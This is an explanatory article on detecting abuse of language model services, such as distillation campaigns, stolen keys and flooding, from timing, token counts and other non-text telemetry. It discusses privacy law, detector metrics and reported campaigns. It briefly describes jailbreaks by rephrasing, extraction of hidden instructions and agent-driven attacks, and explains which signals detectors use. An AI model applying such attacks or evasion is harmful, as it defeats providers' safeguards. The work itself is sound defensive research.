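# Detecting abuse of language model services from timing, length and other non-text measurements

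## What does a model service record besides the text?

A language model service runs a model on the provider's computers and lets customers use it over the internet. A customer opens an account, receives a secret key and sends requests. Each request contains a prompt, and the service returns the model's answer. Language models read and write text in units called tokens, which are often parts of words, and providers usually charge by the token. Chat apps and coding assistants use such services, as do unattended programs that send thousands of requests an hour.

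Some customers abuse these services by copying a model's abilities into a competing model, running up bills on stolen keys, or sending so much traffic that other customers have to wait. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) reports three campaigns that together drew more than 16 million exchanges from the company's Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

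A provider can find customers who abuse its service by reading what they write. It can also use records it already keeps to run the service and bill customers, such as the number of requests, their length and the time between them. Content-free telemetry means measurements of how customers use a model service that neither record the text of prompts or answers nor are derived from it.

### One request, from arrival to last token

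Suppose a customer sends a prompt of 1,200 tokens and asks for a streamed answer, one that arrives piece by piece while the model is still writing. (The numbers in this example are invented.)

The request first reaches a gateway, the software that checks the key and the customer's quota. If the customer is over the quota, the service returns an error instead of an answer and logs a refusal. Bedrock, the model-hosting service of Amazon's cloud division AWS, reserves quota in advance for the input tokens plus the longest answer the request allows, so a customer can hit the limit without ever receiving many tokens. According to AWS's *Monitor bedrock-runtime inference using CloudWatch metrics*, throttled requests are counted separately from both successful requests and errors. A detector that uses only completed requests therefore misses every attempt refused because of the quota. The number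 of throttled requests also depends on how the customer's software retries.

The service records an arrival time for each request it admits. It splits the prompt into tokens, which gives the input token count, and puts the request in a queue. According to vLLM's *Metrics*, the open-source serving engine vLLM records when a request enters the queue, when the scheduler picks it for execution, and each time new tokens are delivered. Most of the timing measurements are differences between two of these times. In the example, the request waits in the queue for 0.05 seconds, but on a busy server the wait can be longer than the computation.

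The next step is prefill, in which the model processes the whole prompt, normally in one pass, and produces the first token of the answer. That pass also produces intermediate results for every prompt token, known as the key-value cache. If a recent request began with exactly the same text, the server can reuse the results from that request and skip part of the work, and it logs how many tokens it skipped. In the example, the first token appears 0.40 seconds after the request arrives.

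During decode, the model writes the remaining tokens one at a time, each in its own pass. Here it writes 301 tokens in all, one every 20 milliseconds, so the last one appears 6.40 seconds after arrival. The service then records the output token count, the total duration, and why the answer ended: the model finished, the answer reached its maximum length, or something aborted the request.

Many services keep no record of each single gap between tokens and store an average instead. Gaikwad defines it in a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force that has since expired, Gaikwad (2026), *Benchmarking Terminology for Large Language Model Serving*:

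time per output token = (total duration − time to first token) / (output tokens − 1)

For the example, this gives (6.40 − 0.40) / (301 − 1) = 0.020 seconds. The denominator excludes the first token because the time to first token already covers it, so the quantity is undefined for a one-token answer. AWS's *Diagnose InvocationLatency increases using output tokens per second (OTPS)* calculates a speed instead, dividing the full output count, including the first token, by the decode time. This raises the speed only slightly for 301 tokens (50.2 tokens per second instead of 50) but doubles it for two tokens.

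| Measurement | Definition | What mainly moves it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arrival time | Moment the service receives the request | The customer |
| Input token count | Tokens in the prompt, including any resent conversation | The customer |
| Cached token count | Input tokens whose processing the server could reuse | Repeated openings, cache size |
| Queue time | From entry into the queue to the start of execution | Load on the server |
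| Time to first token | From sending the request to receiving the first token | Input length, caching, load |
| Inter-token time | Gap between two successive tokens of one answer | Model, hardware, other requests in the batch |
| Output token count | Tokens in the answer | The task, the length limit |
| Total duration | From the start of the request to the last token | Output length |
| Inter-request time | Gap between two successive requests from one account | The customer, and how long answers take |
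| Quota refusals | Requests turned away for exceeding a limit | The customer's rate and retry settings |

The last column matters for detecting abuse because a measurement that mostly reflects the server is poor evidence about the customer. In *A Year in LLM Serving*, Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026) published a year of traffic from a commercial platform, totaling 6.12 billion requests. They found that median duration rises in proportion to output length and barely changes with input length. Time to first token grows mainly with input length, and caching shortens it, most of all for long prompts. These two timings therefore partly repeat the token counts, and the information they add largely reflects the state of the server at that moment.

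Inter-token time depends even less on the customer. A server computes the next token for many requests in one batch, and vLLM records a single timestamp for all the tokens from that round. When requests join or leave the batch, the pace changes for all the others. If memory runs short, the engine may put a half-finished request back in the queue, and the pause counts as one long gap between tokens. Engineers track this unevenness with the standard deviation of the gaps within an answer (jitter) and with the longest gap.

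Inter-request time depends partly on the customer's behaviour and partly on how long the service takes to answer. If the next request in the example arrives 18.40 seconds after the first, the customer spent 6.40 seconds waiting for the answer and paused for the other 12.00. When a program sends each request as soon as the previous answer is complete, the time between requests depends almost entirely on how much the model wrote. It does not depend on the model at all if the program sends requests on a fixed schedule, whether or not answers have come back.

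Timings also depend on where they are measured. Gaikwad separates inter-token time at the server from the time between tokens at the client, because the network may bundle several tokens into one packet, which makes some gaps nearly zero and the next one long. Definitions can differ even within one company. One AWS documentation page defines total duration as starting when the customer sends the request, and another as starting when the service receives it. If the answer is not streamed, all tokens arrive together, so the time to first token equals the total duration. Bedrock has reported time to first token, for streaming requests only, since AWS published *Amazon Bedrock now supports observability of First Token Latency and Quota Consumption* (2026).

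To find an abuser from these measurements, a provider needs a record of each request with an account attached. Standard dashboards don't provide this. vLLM's *Production Metrics* lists counters and histograms for requests waiting, requests running, prompt lengths and much else, but each figure sums over everybody who uses the server, and Bedrock's published figures break down by model. These figures would show a flood of requests but not who sent it. The records that Nixon and colleagues released have one row per request, with an anonymised user identifier, the model, start and completion times, input, output and cached token counts, and time to first token. They don't include labels that mark abuse or individual inter-token times, though anyone can compute the average inter-token time from the other fields.

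Text is often optional in logs of language model calls. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software, has draft rules for recording these calls. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends recording token counts but makes prompts and answers opt-in, with a warning that they are likely to contain sensitive information.

### From requests to sessions and accounts

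Lee (2026), who trained a detector on simulated traffic, calls a single request "almost information-free in isolation" in *Inference-Layer Security*. A prompt that trips a safety filter may come from a curious researcher, a typo or a first attempt at an attack. Lee therefore groups runs of requests from one account into sessions, and the detector analyses each session as a whole. Using an account's entire history would be too coarse, because it would obscure when abuse begins.

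Every request carries a key that identifies the account, but grouping requests into sessions is harder. The interfaces of language models are stateless, so the server keeps no memory of a conversation and the customer's software resends the whole history with each new turn. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SMetric*, studied traffic from coding agents (programs in which a model works through a task by itself, calling tools as it goes) on the model platform Bailian. The requests carried no session identifier, and proxies can hide where a request comes from, so the researchers had to rebuild the sessions afterwards. Their live scheduler needs less information. It tells a first turn from a follow-up by counting the earlier messages in a request, without reading their text.

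Because each request in a conversation resends the earlier turns, the input token count rises from turn to turn. The number of cached tokens also rises, as long as the server still has the earlier turns cached. Counts for a series of unrelated one-off prompts don't rise steadily.

Where no identifier exists, a provider can split an account's stream into sessions at every pause longer than some limit, say 30 minutes. The limit affects every number computed afterwards. With a long limit, the average gap between requests includes lunch breaks. A short one splits a slow human user's requests into sessions of one request each, which have no gaps to average. Coding agents are easier to handle because an agent sends its next request as soon as it has the previous answer and the results of its tools. In the traces of Wang and colleagues, about 90% of all cache reuse happened within roughly 100 seconds.

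The provider then condenses each session into a row of summary statistics. Lee uses the number of requests, the session length in minutes, the total number of tokens, the ratio of output to input tokens, and the mean and standard deviation of the time between requests.

An account does not necessarily correspond to one person. Most users in the year-long trace sent few requests to a few models, but a small number sent very many to a wide range of models, and Nixon and colleagues suspect that these are automated applications, proxy services or agents. One operator can also control many accounts. Anthropic found a proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers, so a single account could carry requests from people with no connection to each other.

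### Three groups of signals

Lee sorts the signals available to a provider into three tiers by how much processing it takes to turn a raw event into a number. Sorting them by what the provider has to look at gives nearly the same three groups.

The service logs the first group directly: request counts, token counts, durations, gaps and quota refusals. Token counts are a borderline case because software must process the text to count them, but the service has to do that anyway to run the model, and it keeps only a length. Cached token counts reveal slightly more, since a high value shows that a prompt began with the same text as an earlier one. Both are still ordinarily considered content-free.

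A second group of measurements comes from running another model or program over the text. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and it is low for formulaic prompts. Safety scores estimate how likely a text is to be harmful. Query-structure entropy measures how much the form of the prompts varies within a session, so it is low when a customer fills in the same template a thousand times. The group also includes embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning.

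Such scores are not content-free telemetry, even if the provider computes them when a prompt arrives, stores them and deletes the prompt. Software still has to read every prompt to produce them, and they carry information about the content. A high safety score, for example, records that somebody probably asked for something dangerous. Hashes, short codes that let a system recognise repeated text, are not content-free for the same reason.

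The third group uses network data or data from several accounts, such as internet addresses, devices or payment methods that accounts share, and bursts of registrations. Anthropic used signals of this kind, including coordinated timing across accounts, against the distillation campaigns. These signals include no text, but unlike a table of token counts, they require the provider to link accounts to one another, and often to people and places.

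Lee's first tier contains flags for traffic from data centres and from virtual private networks (services that hide a customer's address). These flags are network data and fit better in the third group. The tier also contains a count of refusals, which Lee does not define. A refusal is content-free if the gateway rejects a request because the customer is over quota. But if the model declines to answer because the prompt asks for something dangerous, the refusal is a judgement on the text, and a detector that uses it is indirectly using the text.

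### The kinds of abuse

In a distillation campaign, someone queries a model in bulk, often through many accounts, to train another model on its answers. Distillation is also an ordinary technique that laboratories use on their own models. Stolen-key use, also known as LLMjacking, means running requests at someone else's expense, sometimes through a proxy that resells the access. Flooding means sending so many requests, or such long ones, that the service slows down or its costs rise sharply. Bot accounts are fake accounts that one operator controls in large numbers.

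Other kinds of abuse depend on what the text says. Jailbreaking means phrasing a prompt so that the model breaks its safety rules, for instance by putting a forbidden question in the past tense. In harmful requests, users ask for help with things like malware or extortion. In data extraction, they try to make the model reveal its training data, personal information or its hidden instructions. Agent misuse means launching attacks through a model that can run tools and commands.

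The first four are abuses because of who is asking or how much they ask for, so counts and timing are clearly relevant. A single harmful request can be as long as a harmless one and arrive at the same hour, so telemetry can catch it only through some side effect on the rest of the session. Misuse of agents falls between these cases. Lee cites an espionage operation in which the model made thousands of requests, often several per second, a pace that can be detected without reading them.

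### How to score a detector

A detector gives each session a score and flags the sessions that score above a threshold. The base rate is the share of all sessions that are abusive. Recall is the share of abusive sessions that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign sessions that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged sessions that are abusive.

The table applies one invented detector to 100,000 sessions twice, the second time with abuse ten times rarer.

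| | Base rate 1% | Base rate 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abusive sessions | 1,000 | 100 |
| Abusive sessions flagged | 800 | 80 |
| Benign sessions | 99,000 | 99,900 |
| Benign sessions flagged | 1,980 | 1,998 |
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 2% | 2% |
| Precision | 28.8% | 3.8% |
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| AUPRC | 0.23 | 0.03 |

The detector is equally good in both columns, and yet its flags are worth far less in the second. With a base rate of 1%, a bit more than one flagged session in four is abusive. With a base rate of 0.1% it is one in 26, and the provider that suspends every flagged account mostly suspends honest customers. The relation is

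precision = recall × base rate / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Accuracy, the share of sessions classified correctly, does not show the problem. The detector in the first column has an accuracy of 97.8%, while a detector that never flags anything has an accuracy of 99%.

Lowering the threshold increases recall but also false alarms, so researchers often report a figure that covers all thresholds. AUROC, which some papers call AUC, is the chance that a detector scores a random abusive session above a random benign one, with ties counting half. A detector that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. AUROC does not depend on the base rate, so it is convenient for comparing detectors but misleading as a guide to how many false alarms a provider will face. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. It is about equal to the base rate for a detector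 that guesses, and it falls when abuse is rare and false alarms are many. An AUPRC of 0.3 is poor if half the sessions are abusive but fairly good if one in a thousand is.

People outside the companies can only guess the real base rate. Lee knew of no public labelled dataset of abusive traffic and assumed that between 0.01% and 5% of transactions on such a platform are malicious. If the same range held for sessions, the precision of the detector in the table could be from 0.4% to 68%.

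## Why look for abuse without reading the text?

A provider can usually learn more about a customer's intentions from a prompt than from any non-text measurement, so it needs a reason not to read prompts. The most common reasons are privacy, contracts, encryption, cost and the nature of the abuse, though some are stronger than others.

### Secrets and the law

People put information into prompts that they would share with few others. *LLM-Redactor* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) lists names and addresses, customers and project codenames, passwords and access keys, and proprietary code. A provider that stores prompts to search them for abuse also stores this information, and an intruder, a court order or a careless employee could expose it.

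A provider that redacts prompts before reading them may still see secrets. Agyemang and colleagues tested redaction software on 1,300 synthetic prompts in which they had marked the sensitive details. The software combined fixed patterns with a model that recognises names. It left 7% of the details word for word in prompts full of personal data, and 43% in proprietary code. Indirect descriptions such as "the CFO whose wife works at the competitor" survived at least in part 95% of the time.

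European law also favours collecting less. Article 5(1)(c) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for their purpose. The UK regulator, the ICO, advises organisations to work out the minimum they need and hold no more. Ireland's Data Protection Commission says in *Principles of Data Protection* that an organisation should process personal data only if it could not reasonably achieve its purpose otherwise.

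This rule gives a provider a reason to try counts first, and the reason is stronger the less accuracy a detector loses without the text. Storing prompts to detect abuse is hard to justify if a detector works about as well on counts alone, but reading them is easier to defend as necessary if that detector catches far less.

A provider that ignores the text is still subject to data protection law. Article 4 of the GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and it lists online identifiers among the things that can identify someone. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, says in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) that identifying people means distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, even without a name. An abuse detector does this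 when it picks out one person's account for suspension.

The guidelines also give the example of a taxi firm that collects its cars' locations to plan better routes, but can also see when each driver takes a break. Request times can similarly show when an employee who works with a coding assistant all day takes a break. An account used only by a company's server may be different, since the GDPR protects people, not companies.

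Data can be personal for one holder and anonymous for another. The provider knows who pays for each account, while a researcher who receives the same table with random user numbers may have no way to find out. The EDPB asks whether a record is unique, whether someone could link it to other data, and whether it allows inferences about an individual. A year of requests under one user number, as in the trace that Nixon and colleagues released, is almost certainly unique. Under the EDPB's guidelines, uniqueness calls for further analysis but does not by itself make the data personal.

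These rules could still change. The guidelines are a draft, open for comment until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). The European Commission has also proposed a new definition of personal data. In February 2026, the National Law Review reported "marked unease" about it from the EDPB and the EU's data-protection supervisor. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states agreed in October to defend the existing definition in the coming negotiations.

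### Contracts that forbid keeping the text

Some business customers buy access on terms that forbid the provider from keeping prompts after answering them, or forbid its staff from reading them. Either restriction may still allow software to scan prompts as they arrive, and a ban only on staff reading them may also allow the provider to store prompts and scan them later.

A ban on retaining text mainly prevents the provider from going back to the text of earlier requests. A detector that judges whole sessions needs some record of those requests, and counts and times are the obvious data left to store. If the contract allows it, the provider could also keep scores derived from the text.

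The ban also makes flags hard to check. About seven in ten flags from the invented detector in the earlier table were false at a base rate of 1%. A provider that can read the prompts can clear the honest customers. Without them, it has to ask the customer, look for other evidence such as payment records, or act on suspicion.

Records without text are already common. Chen (2026), in *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata*, surveyed eleven gateways, routers and cloud platforms that sit between users and models. At least six can log the model, time and caller of each request without its content, and two of them, OpenRouter and LiteLLM, do so by default. AWS's audit log, CloudTrail, by default records who called which Bedrock model, but not the token counts. So an operator that turns off content logging often still has data it could use to build a detector.

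### When the operator cannot read the prompt

Some services run the model in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a computer that its operator cannot ordinarily look into. Before sending a prompt, the customer's software checks a hardware-signed statement describing the code inside. According to Agyemang and colleagues, this setup protects a prompt from other tenants of the machine and from operators without special privileges, but not from a compromised hardware manufacturer or side channels.

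None of the eight privacy techniques that Agyemang and colleagues compare is meant to hide when requests were made, how many there were or which model they went to. An operator of sealed hardware therefore keeps most of its telemetry. It may not get token counts, because they leave the sealed area only if the software inside reports them, as billing by the token would require.

The operator could still check content by running a classifier inside the sealed area and letting out only the verdict. Customers could verify that this was the code they had agreed to, but many might refuse because they paid for sealed hardware to keep their prompts private. Encryption that lets a server compute on data it cannot read would rule out such a classifier unless the customer cooperated. But according to Agyemang and colleagues, it makes models with more than 100 million parameters take 10,000 to 100,000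 times as long to run, so it is not yet practical for chat.

### Cost, and abuse that no single prompt shows

The invented request from earlier has a prompt of 1,200 tokens and an answer of 301. At about four characters per token, the text takes up about 6,000 bytes, while ten measurements of eight bytes each take up 80. The reduction in computation may matter more, since scanning text usually means running another model over every prompt, while the service has to record most of the counts and times anyway.

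Non-text measurements can also be harder to evade by changing a prompt's wording. Rephrasing a question might get it past a text filter, but it doesn't change when the request arrives. Token counts do depend on language, however. The software that splits text into tokens was often built mainly around English and cuts some other languages into many more pieces, so the same question can have a much higher token count in Burmese. A detector trained on English traffic might therefore mistake ordinary Burmese users for people who send unusually long prompts. Measuring the pause between an answer and the next request avoids this problem.

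The last reason applies mainly to distillation. A student might ask a model to explain a proof step by step, and so might a company that is collecting answers to train a rival model. A filter that looks for harmful content correctly passes both requests. The company's request is abusive because of how many similar requests it sends and how it uses the answers. Even so, the number of requests per account can look modest. The campaigns that Anthropic reported averaged fewer than 700 exchanges per fraudulent account, which a busy developer might reach in a few weeks.

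This is a good argument for looking at many requests together, but a weaker one for ignoring their text. Reading ten thousand prompts together could show that they were built from one template, which is suspicious even if each prompt is harmless.

### What earlier trust-and-safety teams did

Companies that run messaging, email and social media services faced the same choice years before language model providers did, partly because end-to-end encryption prevents some of them from reading messages. Their trust-and-safety teams, which deal with abusive users, developed methods that work without this access. Pfefferkorn (2022) surveyed these teams in *Content-Oblivious Trust and Safety Techniques*. She calls a technique "content-oblivious" if the provider can use it without being able to open users' messages and files at will.

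Between April and June 2021, Pfefferkorn sent a questionnaire to 58 people connected with more than 50 organisations. The analysis used 13 responses from 11 organisations, whose services ranged from a link-sharing site with about 2,000 monthly users to WhatsApp with 2 billion. Pfefferkorn asked respondents which techniques their service used against 12 kinds of abuse, and whether they found content scanning, metadata or user reports most useful against each.

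Nine of the 13 used metadata, all of them against spam and bots. Far fewer used it against abuse that depends on what somebody said. The table gives seven of the 12 categories.

| Type of abuse | Use metadata against it (of 9) | Find metadata most useful (of 13) | Find content scanning most useful (of 13) | Find user reports most useful (of 13) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bots | 9 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
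| Spam | 9 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Phishing and malware | 8 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Child sexual abuse imagery | 8 | 0 | 7 | 2 |
| Harassment | 5 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Hate speech | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Self-harm | 1 | 0 | 2 | 6 |

Across all respondents, metadata was not the sole top choice in any category. Among the nine services that also scanned content, it was the top choice for bots, but with only three votes to two for each alternative. Several respondents said they used metadata to decide which cases a human moderator should read.

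These are opinions from a small sample. Pfefferkorn recruited largely through personal contacts, most of the organisations were American, and the questionnaire did not define "most useful". "Metadata" was also a much broader category than content-free telemetry, since it included internet addresses, usernames, profile pictures, social connections and earlier complaints. The measurement closest to telemetry was the frequency or volume of an account's actions, which all nine services used.

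The survey suggests that volume and timing are well suited to detecting abuse that consists of doing something too often. But user reports, the content-oblivious method that respondents rated highest, hardly carry over to language models. When somebody copies a model's abilities, only the model receives the prompts, so nobody is there to report them, as the recipient of a threatening message could. Stolen keys are an exception, because the owner may notice the bill.

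### What the numbers give away

The provider of an ordinary service has the text in memory while it computes the answer, but a detector that doesn't use the text lets the provider delete it within seconds. A deleted prompt can't leak later, and nobody has to read prompts to run the detector.

Services often keep the numbers longer than the text. Chen found that the self-hosted version of Helicone, one of the gateways in the survey, sets a three-month expiry for the text of requests and answers but not for the metadata. By default, LiteLLM never deletes its spending logs. More people may also see the numbers. In an organisation that uses OpenRouter, every member can see the model, cost and timing of all the other members' usage.

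Removing the account name may not make such records anonymous. In *ZK API Usage Credits*, a forum thread about paying for model requests anonymously, omarespejel argues that a server can still link requests from the same user. Each request has an output token count, a time to first token and a total duration. Some servers also speed up generation by having a small model draft tokens for the large model to check, and the share of drafts accepted varies with the type of task. Given enough requests, omarespejel argues, a simple clustering algorithm could group them by user.

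Requests within a conversation are easy to link. The second turn of the invented conversation includes the first prompt and its answer, so it has at least 1,501 tokens, and few other requests that arrive in the same minutes will fit. Separate conversations share no such history, so an observer would have to rely on habits, such as a preference for long answers late at night. omarespejel's post offers no experiment on linking separate conversations. Its evidence is a flaw in vLLM, since fixed, in which the time to first token revealed whether two requests began with the same text. A test based on only eight shared tokens reached an AUROC of 0.99, but requests that begin with the same text can come from different people.

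The proposed remedy is to sell answers in fixed sizes, for example up to 256, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, at a flat price for each size, and to treat prompts the same way. All requests in a size class would then look the same on the bill. omarespejel estimates that this would cost 20–40% more, because customers would pay for tokens they don't use. A detector would also have only a few possible token counts to work with. A provider has to link accounts to tell whether one person controls fifty of them, but anonymous customers want to prevent such links.

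The name of the model that answered a request can reveal something about the request's text. Many companies now use a router, a program that examines each request and sends it to an expensive model or a cheap one. The log then shows which model answered, and the router made that choice based on the text. The model's name is content-free telemetry only if the customer chose the model.

Chen measured what these choices reveal by running 1.7 million real requests from two public collections of chatbot conversations through existing routers. For the main comparison, Chen arranged for half of the non-sensitive requests to go to the stronger model. Chen compared sensitive requests with non-sensitive ones of similar length, because logs often contain the length anyway.

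One router, RouteLLM, sent harassment and self-harm requests to the stronger model 19 percentage points less often than comparable requests. It sent medical requests there 31 points less often and sexual requests 10 points more often. A second router sent all four kinds to the stronger model less often, though for self-harm the difference was too small to distinguish from zero on new prompts. Repeated prompts in public chat logs can inflate such figures. The 19-point figures count only prompts that were absent from the data Chen had explored beforehand. With all the later data included, they rise to 32 points for harassment and 24 for self-harm.

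A single routing decision reveals little about a person, but many decisions together can reveal more. Chen tried to distinguish users who asked medical questions in at least a fifth of their requests from users who asked none. Twenty RouteLLM decisions per user gave an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.54 for message length alone. This is clearly better than guessing but below the target of 0.75 that Chen had set. The medical labels came from a language model that failed the study's own accuracy check, so this result is exploratory. A router that sorts requests by subject gave an AUROC of 0.92, which Chen considers an upper estimate.

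In the study's main mitigation, the operator divides requests into ten groups by length. Within each group, it sends the same share of every sensitive topic to the stronger model as of everything else, choosing the requests that the router scored highest. With accurate topic labels, this reduced the medical gap from 33 points to 0.1. On a benchmark of questions with known answers and costs, it changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points.

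The mitigation needs something to read every request and label its topic. When a lightweight classifier did this, about half of the medical gap remained. Even with perfect labels, an observer of 20 requests could still pick out users who often asked medical questions with an AUROC of 0.60. Treating all sensitive topics as one group failed, because the router shifts them by different amounts and sometimes in opposite directions.

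### Coarser times, totals, short retention and noise

A provider can also make its telemetry less revealing by storing less detail, but abuse detection often depends on the same detail that a snooper would use.

Suppose a script sends a request every 20 seconds, while a person sends requests at random moments that are also 20 seconds apart on average. With exact times, the two are easy to tell apart because the standard deviation of the gaps is 0 seconds for the script and 20 for the person. If the provider stores only the minute of each request, the script's gaps become a repeating pattern of 0, 0 and 60 seconds, with a standard deviation of 28.3 seconds, compared with 30.4 for the person. The average gap is still 20 seconds for both, but the difference in standard deviation, which was the clearest sign of automation, has almost disappeared.

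Rounding times to the minute gives a person little extra privacy, because the times still show when they start work, have lunch and go to bed. Hiding that would require rounding to the day. Rounding to the minute does make it harder to match a request to an exact moment in another log.

A provider can avoid much of this loss by computing its statistics before it discards the times. For each session it needs only the number of gaps *n*, their sum *A* and the sum of their squares *B*:

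standard deviation = √(*B*/*n* − (*A*/*n*)²)

It can update these three numbers as requests arrive, without storing the time of each one. But if investigators learn next month that a campaign always pauses after 50 requests, they can't check earlier requests for that pattern.

Statistics about one session still describe one account. The EDPB describes aggregate data, by contrast, as data that relate to groups, contain no individual records and are harder to trace to a person, especially when the group is large. Such totals can show that traffic has doubled, but they can't identify the accounts responsible.

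Totals can also reveal one person's figure by subtraction. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company pays its six engineers €550,000 in total and pays a team of five of them €480,000, so the sixth earns €70,000. Anyone with the token totals for a department and for all but one of its members could work out the remaining member's total in the same way.

Totals for each user protect even less if the secret affects the total. Chen's observer reached an AUROC of 0.74 with a user's itemised log and 0.72 with only the number of requests that went to the stronger model. Chen then tested a rule that sent exactly one request in each pair to the stronger model. After an even number of requests, the total was the same for everyone, so it revealed nothing. But the router still chose the model for the first request in each pair, so an observer with the itemised log could ignore every second entry and get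 back to 0.73.

Short retention limits the data that a later breach or subpoena can expose. Article 5(1)(e) of the GDPR also allows a provider to keep data that identify people only for as long as the purpose requires. But short retention makes slow abuse harder to detect. An account that sends 200 requests a day for 60 days sends 12,000 in all, but a detector that keeps seven days of data never holds more than 1,400 of them. It also can't compare this month's behaviour with last month's, and records of a thief's behaviour may be gone by the time the stolen key's owner complains. A provider could keep truly anonymous totals for longer, but these would not help it investigate an account.

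Adding noise means changing each number by a random amount before storing it. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 50 requests. Averaging over 10,000 accounts reduces it to half a request, so a provider can publish accurate figures about its customers as a whole. For a single session the noise stays at 50, which is enough to hide the difference between 40 requests and 80. A detector has to judge single accounts, so noise reduces its accuracy most when an account has little data.

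Averaging more data from the same account reduces the noise for both the detector and the snooper. If the provider adds fresh noise to each session with a typical error of 50, the average over 100 sessions has an error of about 5. The EDPB warns that it is hard to tell when noise is strong enough to prevent linking. In Chen's study, replacing half of the routing decisions with coin flips halved the gap for single requests. But coin flips tend to cancel out over 20 requests while a habit remains, so an observer of 20 requests did almost as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.69 instead of 0.72.

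## Which counts, lengths and gaps differ between abusive and ordinary sessions?

BurstGPT and ServeGen, two public traces of ordinary use, record how requests arrive at a service, but like other public traces they have no labels for abuse. According to Lee, providers have little reason to publish labelled traffic, because it would reveal how much abuse had got through, invite legal trouble, and show attackers which patterns the detectors look for.

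The evidence therefore comes from three other sources. Lee's simulator gives a full set of measurements for each session, but they depend on settings Lee chose. Anthropic has published totals for real campaigns, but not session logs. Honeypots, which are decoy servers that record whoever contacts them, produce detailed logs but have no ordinary customers for comparison.

### A simulated distiller and a simulated power user

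Lee compares a distillation account in the middle of a campaign with a power user, an honest customer who uses the model heavily. The first six rows below are Lee's approximate figures, and the last four are calculated from them.

| Measurement | Distillation account | Power user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sessions per day | 4 | 5 |
| Requests per session | 33 | 25 |
| Mean inter-request time | 3 s | 12 s |
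| Standard deviation of inter-request time | 8 s | 45 s |
| Total tokens per session | 1,800 | 3,000 |
| Share of use through the programming interface | 95% | 25% |
| Requests per day | 132 | 125 |
| Tokens per request | 55 | 120 |
| Session duration | 1.6 min | 4.8 min |
| Active time per day | 6.4 min | 24 min |

Lee set these figures from "domain priors and published estimates" rather than from observations, and calls them illustrative. Lee judges that the numbers of sessions, requests and tokens overlap too much to separate the two accounts, that the mean gap helps somewhat, and that the spread of the gaps is the "key signal".

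The distiller's gaps are irregular, with a standard deviation of 8 seconds around a mean of 3, although Lee describes them as regular. If requests arrived at random moments, the standard deviation would be about equal to the mean. With these settings, most gaps must be very short and a few long. The standard deviation is 2.7 times the mean for the distiller and 3.75 times for the power user, so most of the difference between their standard deviations of 8 and 45 seconds comes from the distiller's faster pace, not from a steadier rhythm.

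The token counts are harder to believe, because 55 tokens have to cover both the prompt and the answer. In February 2026, Anthropic published a prompt resembling ones it had seen repeated at scale. The prompt tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and has about 240 characters, or about 60 tokens at four characters each. That is already more than 55 tokens, without counting the answer or any data to analyse.

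Short answers would make sense for someone collecting short facts, and Lee simulated a similar attacker, who covers a field of knowledge piece by piece. Lee leaves out a second kind of distillation, in which the attacker gives the model long tasks that require tools and records each step. But all three campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February targeted agentic reasoning, tool use and coding. A figure of 55 tokens per request is implausible for an attacker collecting long answers of that kind. The power user's 120 also looks low, since each turn of a conversation resends the earlier ones.

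The three-second gaps are possible only because the answers are short. At 20 milliseconds per token, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 20 seconds. A script that waits for each answer before sending the next request would have gaps of more than 20 seconds, compared with the power user's 12. So a distiller who collects long answers one at a time could look slower than an honest customer, which is the reverse of the pattern in Lee's table. The distiller would have to send several requests at once to get shorter gaps.

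### Requests per session and per day

A distillation campaign needs many examples to copy a model, but its operator can choose how many accounts to spread the requests across. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), reports the traffic and number of accounts for four campaigns that the company attributes to Chinese AI developers. The last column divides the traffic by the number of accounts and days.

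| Campaign | Exchanges | Period | Accounts | Per account per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million | 1 day | More than 3,500 | About 860 |
| Zhipu, reasoning extraction | 770,609 | 10 days | 273 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | More than 400,000 | 20 days | More than 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot, relayed requests | Almost 300,000 | 10 days | 5,380 | About 6 |

The division assumes that every account was active for the whole period. If the provider banned some accounts early and the operator replaced them, each account was busier while it was active. Even so, the busiest campaign sent about 150 times as many requests per account as the quietest. Lee's simulated distiller sent 132 requests a day, which falls between the two.

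Moonshot's figure is low because, according to Anthropic, the company was silently forwarding its own customers' requests to Claude, showing them Claude's answers and saving at least some of the exchanges for training. The requests came from people and programs with ordinary tasks. A casual user might send six requests a day, so a limit on daily requests would catch Alibaba's accounts long before Moonshot's.

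The same company's campaigns can also differ. Moonshot's earlier campaign, disclosed in February, drew more than 3.4 million exchanges through hundreds of accounts, according to Anthropic. If that means fewer than 1,000, each account averaged more than 3,400 exchanges. The average across all the accounts disclosed that month was under 700, which doesn't reflect how much more heavily Moonshot's accounts were used.

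High volume is also common among honest customers. A coding agent that completes a step every ten seconds sends 360 requests an hour and passes Alibaba's daily average in under two and a half hours. A researcher who tests a model on 5,000 exam questions sends that many requests in an afternoon, all built from the same template. Companies do the same when they run batch jobs over archives of contracts or support tickets.

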